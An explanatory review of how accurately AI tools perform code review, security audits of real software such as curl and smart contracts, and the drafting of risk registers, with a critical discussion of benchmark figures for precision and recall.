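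The models also had difficulty tracking the defects they found. Haiku gave the right status for 80% of the defects it had correctly identified, and Qwen3 Max did so for 44% of its own. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.542 to 0.310 when it worked inside PR-Agent, an existing review tool, perhaps because PR-Agent's developers designed it for a single round.

### When the list of defects is incomplete

If a reviewer makes ten comments on a pull request and one matches a recorded defect, its measured precision is 10%. But if five of the other nine describe real problems that nobody recorded, its true precision is 60%, and it has raised four false alarms instead of nine.

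Recall is harder to correct than precision, because it takes a search for defects the reviewer never mentioned, not just a reading of its comments by hand. If the record lists four defects and the reviewer found one of them, its measured recall is 25%. Adding five real defects that it found but the record omits raises its recall to six out of nine, or 67%. But a more thorough search might turn up another 11 defects that the reviewer missed, and its recall would then be six out of 20, or 30%.

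The distortion is at least as large in real data. The four tools on c-CRAB wrote 3,528 comments. If each pass came from a single comment, about 7% of the comments led to a pass. But two people who read 92 of the comments judged 77 (84%) useful. A precision of 7% would therefore have been badly misleading, even though "useful" is a looser standard than matching a human reviewer's concern, because it includes suggestions for improvement, and the 92 comments came from only six pull requests.

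Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues also found gaps in Martian's list of 136 issues. The list omitted 41 concerns, each raised by tools from at least three vendors. Several tools can make the same mistake, so some of the 41 may not be real. But people have reviewed these 50 pull requests several times, and each review has found real issues that the previous one missed. The list also includes six issues that none of 20 tools caught.

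To avoid treating every unmatched comment as wrong, *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated. A confirmed comment matches a human reviewer's concern. A plausible comment is correct and reasonable, but no human reviewer made the same point. A fabricated comment refers to code or describes a bug that does not exist. In the example of ten comments, this would give one confirmed, five plausible and up to four fabricated. The plausible category is generous, however, because it includes every unmatched comment that is not fabricated.

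Low precision on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is bad. Low recall is stronger evidence, because recall counts only listed defects, so gaps in the list don't explain the misses. The median commercial tool found 46.7% of the listed issues in Martian's pull requests. The four tools on c-CRAB together failed 58.5% of the tests, although some of those tests accepted only one particular fix.

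Better labels would not remove all the false alarms. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues asked experts to judge 150 comments from 11 tools against the code, without a list of defects. The experts found that 60.7% of the comments identified a real issue and the rest did not.

### Scores based on what developers do

For the larger part of CodeReviewBench, which doesn't use a list, software collects public pull requests from GitHub every day. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, checks whether the developer later acted on each of the AI reviewer's comments. By November 2026, it had judged more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools. In the month to 20 April, a tool called Cubic had the highest precision (75.5%) and F1 (57.6%), and CodeRabbit had the highest recall (49.9%).

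These scores leave out more than half of the pull requests, because nobody did anything on them after the review. A correct comment that the developer chose to ignore counts as wrong. Recall covers only the problems that developers fixed, so a bug that everyone missed never counts. When a tool's comment prompts a fix, that problem is added to the list used to measure the tool's recall.

The ranking of 11 tools by precision was similar to their ranking on the expert list (rank correlation 0.69), but the F1 rankings were practically uncorrelated (−0.05). The data can therefore help a team choose a tool whose comments are worth reading, but is a poor guide to which tool finds the most bugs. Most of the researchers work for Martian, and two others work for Greptile and Augment, which sell tools that the benchmark ranks.

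*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that the software company Atlassian developed, tested in its own teams and now sells. Atlassian reports that over a year, in more than 1,900 repositories, the tool sped up development cycles by 30.8% and reduced the number of human-written review comments by 35.6%. According to ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026), the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and 38.7% of its comments led to a code change. OpenAI's reviewer scored 46% to 53% on a similar measure.

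None of Atlassian's figures measures accuracy. People may have written fewer comments because the tool had already caught the problems, or because they were reviewing less carefully. The time savings may not carry over to other companies. In an earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after AI review was introduced, although the trend varied between projects.

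*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that, among 3,109 pull requests, developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI comments. Another possible explanation is that maintainers never looked at the pull requests they had no interest in merging, leaving them with only AI reviews.

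### Which defects the reviewers miss

MCR-Bench has the most detailed results by type of defect. The table shows how often the models identified a selection of types.

| Type of defect | Share of all defects | Found, average of seven models | Found by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks for errors or unexpected states | 4.8% | 56% | 65% |
| Built-in documentation and type annotations | 5.6% | 51% | 70% |
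| Faulty logic | 13.4% | 50% | 65% |
| Security and privacy | 0.6% | 42% | 57% |
| Missing or weak tests | 9.0% | 41% | 54% |
| Performance | 3.7% | 40% | 54% |
| Poor organisation of code | 9.6% | 39% | 57% |

On c-CRAB, too, the tools did relatively well on incorrect behaviour and unusual inputs. They did worst on design and documentation, and passed only 7.9% to 27.0% of the maintainability tests. Such problems often depend on a project's own conventions. In one pull request, a human reviewer asked the developer to detect a particular computing environment the way the rest of the project did. The submitted code was not wrong in itself, so a reviewer unfamiliar with the project had little reason to object.

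The results differ most on performance defects. Four of the five models in Kumar and colleagues' test found none, and GPT-5 Turbo found 4.5%, apparently one out of 22. A typical example is code that fetches a list of orders and then queries the database again for each order. This is harmless with ten orders but very slow with 100,000, and the diff rarely shows how many there will be. Kumar and colleagues conclude that current models can't find such defects, but GPT-5.2 found 52% of the performance defects in MCR-Bench, where it could also read the discussion. The failure may therefore be specific to reviews where the model sees only the diff.

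Security results also vary. The five models in Kumar and colleagues' test found about 70% of the security defects, but many of these defects were planted textbook mistakes. MCR-Bench has only about 34 security defects, too few to support a firm conclusion. On MCR-Bench, the models found about 52% of major and critical defects and 40% of minor and trivial ones, a modest difference by severity.

It is unclear how much the programming language affects a model's score. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Haiku's F1 was 0.485 for Go, 0.272 for TypeScript and 0.209 for Python. However, real pull requests made up 19% of the Go samples, 30% of the TypeScript samples and 51% of the Python samples, which could explain the whole ranking. In MCR-Bench, TypeScript had the lowest F1 for six of the seven models, but usually by a small margin. Haiku's scores ranged from 0.520 for TypeScript to 0.599 for JavaScript.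 The seventh model, Qwen3 Max, scored 0.153 on C# and at least 0.388 on each of the other four languages.

Most models get worse as a review goes on. Haiku's F1 on MCR-Bench fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.53 in the fifth and 0.29 in the tenth. GPT-5.2's fell less, from 0.60 to 0.57 and then 0.50. Few pull requests last ten rounds, so the tenth-round figures are unreliable. Many of the mistakes came from losing track of earlier rounds. About a third of the false positives were defects that the developer had already fixed, and a quarter of the misses were unfixed defects that the model had stopped mentioning. In another 15% of the misses, the model mistook a partial fix for a complete one.

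Developers have since replaced many of the models that produced these results. GPT-5.5 is among the newest with published results. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ran it on Martian's pull requests in their own harness, and it found 48 of the 136 issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found 48 in the same harness, though not the same ones, so the harness may have limited both scores. In a simpler harness that sent each change to the model once, recall varied by 15.4 percentage points across four model families. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* also tests GPT-5.5, along with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only on instruction files for coding agents.

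None of these benchmarks has published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. A stronger model might find many more defects when run in the simpler harness but hardly any more in the other.

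## How accurate security audits are in real software

A security audit of a whole program usually has no list of defects to check against, unlike a pull-request benchmark, which has at least an incomplete one. The auditor reports the vulnerabilities it suspects (bugs an attacker could use to do harm), and people check each report. These checks can measure the auditor's precision but not its recall.

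Between 2025 and 2026, published precision figures rose from below 20% to above 90%. Models and harnesses improved a great deal, but the tests also covered different software, and the people who checked the findings used different definitions of "correct".

### Two coding agents in 2025

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) and OpenAI's Codex (running o4-mini), on 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Each agent looked for one type of flaw at a time, and Semgrep's researchers checked every finding by hand. Claude Code reported 330 flaws, of which 46 (14%) were real, and Codex reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real. Semgrep calls these percentages "true positive rates", a term that usually means recall,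 but they measure precision.

The table shows how many of the reported flaws of each type were real.

| Type of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Opening another user's data by changing an identifier in a request | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Slipping commands into a database query | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
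| Making the server send requests to an address the attacker chooses | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Planting a script that runs in other visitors' browsers | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |

Semgrep concludes that Claude Code understood context well, which helped it notice missing permission checks on users' data, but lost track of data that passed through several files. The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin, because ten of the 13 real flaws in the second row came from a single application. Every such report was correct in that application, compared with only 3 of 49 in the other ten applications.

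Semgrep probably got more false positives because its prompt stated that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked the agent to find them all. An agent that accepts this premise will tend to report something even when the code is sound. Mozilla's prompt has the same premise, but its harness also requires a test that triggers the bug. Semgrep's agents had to explain each flaw but not demonstrate it. Semgrep also counted a finding as false when the agent suggested strengthening code that was already safe. Some of those suggestions were harmless, but others would have broken working code.

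The results changed from run to run. Semgrep gave Claude Code the same prompt three times on one application and got 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. This causes trouble for companies that track vulnerabilities automatically, because their software often assumes that a finding missing from the latest scan has been fixed.

Semgrep sells code-analysis tools, so it benefits from showing that a coding agent alone is not enough. Both models are now old, and the test is mainly useful as a record of how well general-purpose agents performed in the summer of 2025.

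### Research tools on whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested five research tools that combine a language model with conventional program analysis, and compared them with two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. The tools ran on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which were already old when the study appeared in January 2026.

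The first test measured recall on 222 known vulnerabilities, 64 of them in C and C++ code. Of the two language-model tools for those languages, RepoAudit found 27 of the 64 and KNighter found none, for an average recall of 21%. Language-model tools had an average recall of about a third on the Java vulnerabilities. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the C and C++ vulnerabilities and about a tenth of the Java ones.

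Most of these tools look for a path from a *source*, where dangerous data enters or a program reserves memory, to a *sink*, where the harm occurs. They miss a flaw if they fail to recognise either end. In one example from the Linux kernel, a function reserves memory and then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL missed this because its rules cover the standard commands for reserving memory but not the kernel's own command, `dev_alloc_skb`. For this test, the researchers gave RepoAudit the right sources and sinks, which its users would normally have to work out themselves.

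For the second test, Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 active projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. Two of the researchers checked up to ten warnings per tool and project. Checking the 385 warnings took more than 150 hours, an average of at least 23 minutes each, and only 22 were real. Adding up the paper's tables gives 11 real flaws among 248 warnings from the language-model tools (4%) and 11 among 137 from the static analysers (8%). These numbers are too small to show that static analysers are more precise, but there is no sign in them that adding a language model had solved the problem of false alarms.

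The most common cause, behind 136 of the 363 false positives, was that a tool followed the data through only a few function calls and missed what happened further along. In another 69 cases, the tool misidentified a source or sink. The language-model tools also made their own mistakes. For example, Vim contains two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no version of the program includes both. The model treated one as running after the other and reported a flaw on a path that cannot exist.

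A language model did help in some places. On a multimedia project called gpac, CodeQL raised more than 6,000 warnings, and 4,827 of them were about missing checks that a single coding convention made unnecessary. RepoAudit accounted for the convention and did not report those cases. But it took an average of seven and a half hours per project, and another tool, LLMDFA, took 33 hours, while Semgrep finished in under a minute.

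### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can fix important software before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, though the update gives no figure for the rate.

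Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. The reviewers reproduced each problem where they could and graded its severity again. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. So 165 findings were wrong, and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had claimed.

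Anthropic applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimates that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code. This assumes that the 1,752 reviewed findings are typical of the rest. Anthropic does not say how it chose them. The estimate would be too high if, for example, the reviewers had begun with the most convincing reports.

One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built a working attack that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. Unlike a crash, a working attack is also good evidence of how serious a flaw is.

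The precision figure has since risen. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), its public figures include every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude had produced by 2 November, a total of 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those as valid.

However, the 94.2% does not describe what software maintainers receive. Anthropic lists 1,862 findings that it reported after the outside review and 3,225 that it sent directly to maintainers. It warns that the direct reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, may include false positives. Anthropic says it sends unreviewed findings when maintainers ask for them, so those maintainers do the triage themselves.

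Claude Mythos Preview is certainly much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, but the difference between 14% in 2025 and 94% in 2026 can't all be credited to better models. Semgrep used one short prompt and no filter. Many of the flaws in its Python applications were access-control mistakes, which, unlike memory errors in C code, cause no crash for AddressSanitizer to report. No published test runs the old and new models on the same applications with the same harness and reviewers.

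### How serious the findings were

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. For a flaw that is still secret, the ledger shows only a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm the finding has not changed.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. By then, the ledger listed 2,736 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 and marked two as duplicates. Another 2,096 had gone to maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and 191 seemed not to have been sent yet.

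Garrity doubts Anthropic's precision figure, which was then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because withdrawing a finding can take a day but a fix takes weeks, so withdrawals will outnumber fixes at first. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings were false, they would be 9% of the ledger, which is consistent with a precision of about 91%. However, maintainers had not yet settled most of the reported findings, and some of those may also turn out to be wrong.

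The ledger's totals are not reliable either. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger listed 202. Anthropic's separate list of public vulnerability records had 70 entries, compared with 82 in the main ledger. Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and did not review it enough.

His evidence on severity is stronger. Claude and the software's maintainers both rated the severity of some entries. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

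This result and Anthropic's 62.4% come from different samples. Anthropic's sample contains only findings that the model had rated high or critical, including some that turned out to be false, and security firms did the second rating. The ledger sample contains findings of any severity that the maintainers had received and rated, but Garrity does not say how many. Leaving out the false findings makes the figures easier to compare. The firms kept 69% of the real findings in Anthropic's sample at high or critical, while the maintainers kept at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, because they rated 51.3% of the ledger findings that high and Claude rated 91.5% that high.

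Both companies have a commercial interest. Anthropic gains from impressive totals because it sells Claude, including a security product based on it. VulnCheck sells its own assessments of which vulnerabilities matter, so it gains if customers distrust an AI developer's ratings. But Anthropic's figures also show that the model's findings are exaggerated, so the two sources disagree only on how much.

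Garrity guesses that the model used a generic instruction for grading severity. He cannot test this because the ledger omits the individual scores behind each rating, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. A model that reads only the source code also lacks some of the facts needed to rate severity. The code may not show that nearly every user turns off the faulty feature, or that another program blocks the attack first. Maintainers usually know such things, but they can also be wrong, as Mozilla was about some of its Firefox bugs.

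Inflated ratings matter because people use severity to decide which findings to look at first. If a team receives 100 findings and the model rates 92 of them high or critical, the ratings hardly help the team choose where to start.

### Three precision figures from one scan

The missing upload check in the earlier example is a real bug, because the website's code no longer does what the company's rules require. It is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it. A stranger could crash the server if the upload page is open to the public, but if only the company's two administrators can reach the page, most security teams would call the missing check an ordinary bug. The vulnerability is serious only if the crash does a lot of damage, for instance by stopping a hospital's booking system.

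Each of these categories is a subset of the one before, so the same list of findings has lower precision at each step. Two scans of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, show how large the drop can be. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first. In May 2026, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received a report that someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview had produced for him. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described limitations that curl's documentation already explained.

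The second scan came in November from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining one was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

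| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Real problems | Vulnerabilities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 45 | 41 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 45 findings reported by the November scan, 91% were real problems, 11% were vulnerabilities and none were serious vulnerabilities. The first figure would please a developer who wants better code, but a security team that has to investigate every claimed vulnerability would care more about the second. The model's mistake was to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. The lack of serious ones was not a grading error, since the model had rated 44 of the findings low severity and one medium.

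Stenberg adds that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the team would have accepted more of the 45 earlier in the year. Even so, about 43% of all vulnerability reports to curl in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% in this scan.

Curl is also an unusually hard target. Before May, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, and conventional tools had checked the code for years. As with the careful team in the earlier example, precision falls when fewer faults are left to find. Many of Glasswing's 1,000 projects have probably had far less scrutiny. So the curl scans do not contradict the 90.6%, but that figure is unlikely to apply to a well-maintained project.

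After the first scan, Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found better bugs than earlier AI tools. But he thinks AI tools in general are much better at finding security flaws than traditional analysers. The May report described about 20 further bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false positives.

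### What the scans missed

None of these precision figures measures recall. Glasswing's figure would be 90.6% whether the model had found nearly every serious flaw in those projects or only one in a hundred.

The May scan found one vulnerability in curl. When Stenberg wrote about the project's annual meeting in late May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more for October, including one "rather significant" flaw that led the team to bring the release forward. By November the year's total was 81. Some of these flaws may be in code that developers added after the scan, and people may already have known about others, but the scan is still unlikely to have caught most of what was there.

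Precision can also stay the same while recall changes a lot. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that the company's own product found 3.5 times as many real flaws as a carefully written prompt, at similar precision. The product first uses conventional analysis to list the *endpoints*, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, and then directs the model to them. Without this help, models missed up to 90% of the endpoints. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but it supports a plausible explanation that recall is low because models leave much of the relevant code unread.

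### EVMbench, a test of recall on known flaws

Measuring recall requires software whose flaws are already known. EVMbench uses smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. A flaw in one can let a thief take the funds within seconds, usually for good. OpenAI released the benchmark in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It contains 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 past audits, and most of those audits were public contests in which independent auditors competed to find flaws.

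*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains how the scoring works and repeats the test with more models. An agent reads the code and writes a report. Another model, GPT-5, compares the report with each known flaw and decides whether the agent found it. The score is the share of the 120 known flaws that the agent found. False alarms don't lower the score, no matter how many the report contains.

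The best agent in the original test found 45.6% of the flaws. In the repeat, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most, 57 of 120 flaws (47.5%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro was second with 45 flaws. Changing the harness changed the same model's score by up to five percentage points. Most agents ran only once, so small gaps between them are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The agents did well on familiar mistakes, such as a function that doesn't check who is calling it, but badly on flaws that depend on how several parts interact. In a digital wallet from Coinbase, an instruction to remove an owner identified the owner only by position in a list, and anyone could repeat the instruction on another blockchain. If a different owner held that position there, the wallet would remove the wrong person. Only one of the 26 agents noticed this flaw. On another project, no agent found either of the two known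 flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 declared one of the faulty mechanisms secure. A false assurance like that can do more harm than reporting nothing, because it may lead a human auditor to skip the code.

Most of the 40 audits were public before the companies trained the newer models, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade (65%), and the weakest of eight agents identified it in 30%. Memory may still have helped the models in the first test, even though the score was higher in this one, because these flaws may be easier to find than the ones in the contests. An attacker had already found each of them.

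Five of the agents also tried to carry out the thefts on a copy of the blockchain from just before each attack, with six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, even though every flaw was real. A harness that reported only findings with a working attack would have had zero recall on these contracts. Newer models are better at building attacks, but an auditor that has to prove a flaw before reporting it will still leave out real flaws it cannot prove.

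The list of known flaws also contains mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts and is developing AI tools, read the newest audits in the benchmark and found four "high severity" flaws that no attacker could exploit. One supposed attack requires a number to drop below zero and wrap round to a huge value, but the contract's programming language stops the transaction instead. An agent that correctly reported no flaw there would lose a point. Removing the four would put Claude Opus 4.6's recall between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of them it was credited with finding. That is a small change, but OpenZeppelin checked only a few of the 40 audits.

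EVMbench cannot measure precision. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) points out that the benchmark lists only some of the flaws from each audit, so unmatched findings may be correct, as in the pull-request benchmarks. Nethermind sells AuditAgent, which filters its findings before showing them. The company reports that AuditAgent found 74% of the listed flaws before filtering and 67% afterwards. The filter therefore removed about one in ten of the listed flaws it had found, but EVMbench cannot show how many false alarms the filter removed.

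## How language models draft risk registers, and what goes wrong

A risk register lists events that may never happen, so a model drafting one can't support an entry by reproducing a crash or showing a failing test, as it could for a security flaw that already exists in code. The model also needs facts about the organisation that may not be written down anywhere.

### The drafting steps

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to screen loan applications and wants a risk register for it. The drafter first describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and the people it affects, then lists what could go wrong, such as the system rejecting people who would have repaid. The drafter scores each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and many organisations multiply the two scores. Finally, the drafter proposes controls, which are measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful, and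 names an owner for each risk.

Westergård, whose thesis describes an AI assistant for this work, explains that people fill in the register's columns over time. A new risk needs only a number, a description and a date. People add the scores when they assess the risk, then the actions and their deadlines. The risk needs an owner by the time the organisation plans those actions. The owner must make sure that somebody carries them out, but doesn't have to do it personally. The organisation repeats the cycle, perhaps every month or every year, because the risks change.

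A language model can help with every step, but it can draw only on its training data, what the user gives it, and what it can look up or infer. It cannot use knowledge that no one has written down, or confidential records that no one has supplied.

| Step | What a model can draw from text | What only the organisation knows |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Its purpose, data and design | How staff really use it |
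| List risks | Risks and incidents recorded for similar systems | Near misses that nobody reported, recent changes in the business |
| Score likelihood and impact | Published failure rates, the definitions of the scale | How often the problem happens here, how much loss is bearable |
| Propose controls | Standard measures | Which measures it can afford, and whether the existing ones work |
| Name owners | Job titles | Who has the authority, money and time to act |

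For example, the lender's loan officers may have begun using the screening score to set interest rates, although the system's documentation mentions only approval and rejection. A model that works from the documentation will describe the intended use and miss the risks of setting rates with the score.

Some entries, such as how many wrongful rejections the lender is willing to accept, are decisions that no document can settle. Westergård tested the assistant at Inclus, a company that makes risk-management software, and interviewed its chief executive, who thought that AI could technically set an organisation's objectives and its appetite for risk, but that organisations should not let it.

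### Retrieving risks from existing records

A model asked only to "list the risks of a loan-screening system" will answer from what it learned in training. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a search program finds the stored passages that most resemble the request, and the model uses them to write its answer. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts risk reports for AI models in this way.

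RiskRAG draws on two collections. The first comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, often with a *model card* describing the model's uses and limits. The second is the AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed badly. It held 649 incidents when the researchers copied it in March 2024.

The user describes a model, and RiskRAG finds the cards of the most similar models, along with the most similar incidents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrites the risks in a standard form that starts with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It is also supposed to drop risks that don't apply and adapt the others. For example, if a card warns that a model trained on English text under-represents other cultures, and the new model was trained on Chinese text, GPT-4o should change the warning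 to match.

Another program puts the risks in context by having a language model list possible uses for the new model in 46 fields and rank them by likelihood. RiskRAG keeps the top four and links each risk to the uses it could affect. It also takes mitigation measures from the same model cards and links them to the risks.

A risk ranks higher if it affects more of the four uses, and risks that came from real incidents get extra priority. In one example from Rao and colleagues, disclosing personal data ranks above repeating biases in the training data because the disclosure risk came from an incident report. They call the ranking a simple initial method.

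The resulting rank reflects how many of the four example uses a risk affects, not its likelihood or impact. If lending is one of those uses, a minor annoyance that affects all four would rank above a risk that could do great damage but affects only lending. The lender would still have to score the risks for itself.

Rao and colleagues measured RiskRAG's accuracy on 215 popular models whose cards already listed risks. They gave RiskRAG only the models' descriptions and compared the risks it generated with those on the cards. A program counted two risks as the same if their meanings were close enough.

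| Similar cards retrieved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 75% |
| 15 | 15% | 78% |

These figures are for the search method that the researchers chose for their user studies. They chose ten cards to balance coverage against length. The precision figures are probably too low because the reference lists are incomplete, as they are on the pull-request benchmarks. When the researchers inspected the results for the ten most downloaded models, most of the retrieved risks were relevant and missing from the original cards. Near-duplicates caused some of the remaining loss of precision.

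The recall figures may be too high. If the card's author overlooked a risk, RiskRAG's failure to find it doesn't count as a miss. The researchers also removed only exact copies from their collection, so RiskRAG may sometimes have found a lightly edited version of the text it had to reproduce.

Rao and colleagues then ran two user studies. In the first, 50 developers each read a RiskRAG report on one language model and the original model card of another, then wrote to an imaginary manager asking to use a model in hiring. Of these developers, 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, the developers rated RiskRAG 4.46 for the range of risks it covered, against 3.40 for the original cards, and 4.08 against 3.08 for clear ways to reduce those risks. One of the system's main aims was to fit the risks to a particular use, but its score for relevance to the hiring task was 4.27 against 4.04,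 a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for a media company, once before and once after reading about the risks. Three of the researchers graded the participants' written reasons. Developers and designers gave better reasons after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading the original cards. The difference for media professionals was not statistically significant.

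Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues interpret a larger fall in confidence with RiskRAG as a sign of healthy caution, but the extra fall was not statistically significant in any of the three groups. Because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no clear right answer, the study cannot show that people chose better with RiskRAG, only that some gave fuller arguments for their choice.

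### Cleaning up an existing register

Westergård's assistant, which runs on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, reads a risk register that people have already written, searches a library of company papers and published reports, and proposes changes. A person has to accept or reject each change, partly to stop errors and partly because people who take no part in the process are less likely to act on the risks.

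By March 2025, Inclus's own register contained 58 risks, nine of them without a description. Some overlapped, such as "Reputation risk" and "Negative public perception". With the assistant's help, the number fell to 35 by June. The assistant's proposals merged 30 risks into nine, deleted eight others and added six. They also improved the names or descriptions of another 20. The chief executive said this kind of work had taken him two days by hand and took minutes with the assistant.

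Employees rated the new register higher on all nine questions that the thesis reports. Their average score for whether it included all relevant risks rose from 3.43 to 4.29 out of 5. But only eight people answered the first questionnaire and seven the second, and there was no comparison group. Westergård also worked at Inclus, built the assistant and was its main user. Employees may rate a register as complete because they don't know which risks are missing.

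The assistant's work was uneven. In one session it proposed ten new risks, of which the user accepted three as written, merged four and discarded three. When asked what to remove or combine, it named 18 risks, but ten of these were its own earlier suggestions. It once listed every risk correctly and then miscounted them. None of its nine tools could assign an owner to a risk, and only people scored likelihood and impact.

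Merging rows can also hide a serious risk. In the four mergers that Westergård shows in detail, the new row's scores ended up near the middle of the old ones. That is harmless when the old rows were duplicates, but one merger combined four risks that described the same issue at different scales. If a specific risk with a score of 15 is merged with a vague one with a score of 6, the new row might score about 10 and get less attention than the specific risk did. Westergård reports that no relevant topic disappeared from the register, but a serious risk could still have ended up with a lower score.

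### Missing and generic risks

A retrieval system can only find risks that somebody has recorded. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that RiskRAG may miss *systemic* harms, which affect society or whole institutions, because these take a long time to appear and even incident reports capture them poorly. There may also be no model on Hugging Face similar to a lender's screening model trained on its own customers' data.

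The collections can also distort the ranking. If journalists report some kinds of AI failure more often than others, those kinds will dominate the incident database and RiskRAG will give them more prominence. Rao and colleagues suggest adding other incident collections to reduce this bias. Many similar model cards can skew the list of risks in the same way.

Retrieval can also produce risks that don't apply. RiskRAG reported that one model could create misleading images, although the model takes in images and produces only text. Such errors became rarer when the researchers emphasised the type of input and output in their instructions to GPT-4o.

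Generic risks are harder to get rid of because people write so many of them. Of the 461,181 model cards that Rao and colleagues collected in July 2024, only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's. A model that imitates these sections will produce phrases such as "may give biased results", which applies to almost any AI system and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

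A better entry for the lender would be "rejects seasonal workers who would repay, because it treats the months between jobs as lost income". It identifies the people, the decision and the cause, so the lender can look up how many seasonal workers applied and what happened to them. If an entry would still be true with another product's name in it, it is probably too generic and needs more detail.

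At Inclus, the only category about the company's own situation, "Special threats and opportunities for Inclus", went from seven risks to none. The assistant had labelled it too vague and proposed moving its contents elsewhere or deleting them. That may have been right, but some employees later asked for more concrete examples and for new risks that nobody had foreseen. Employees' rating of how well the register covered unforeseen risks had risen only from 2.50 to 2.86, and the increase could be due to chance.

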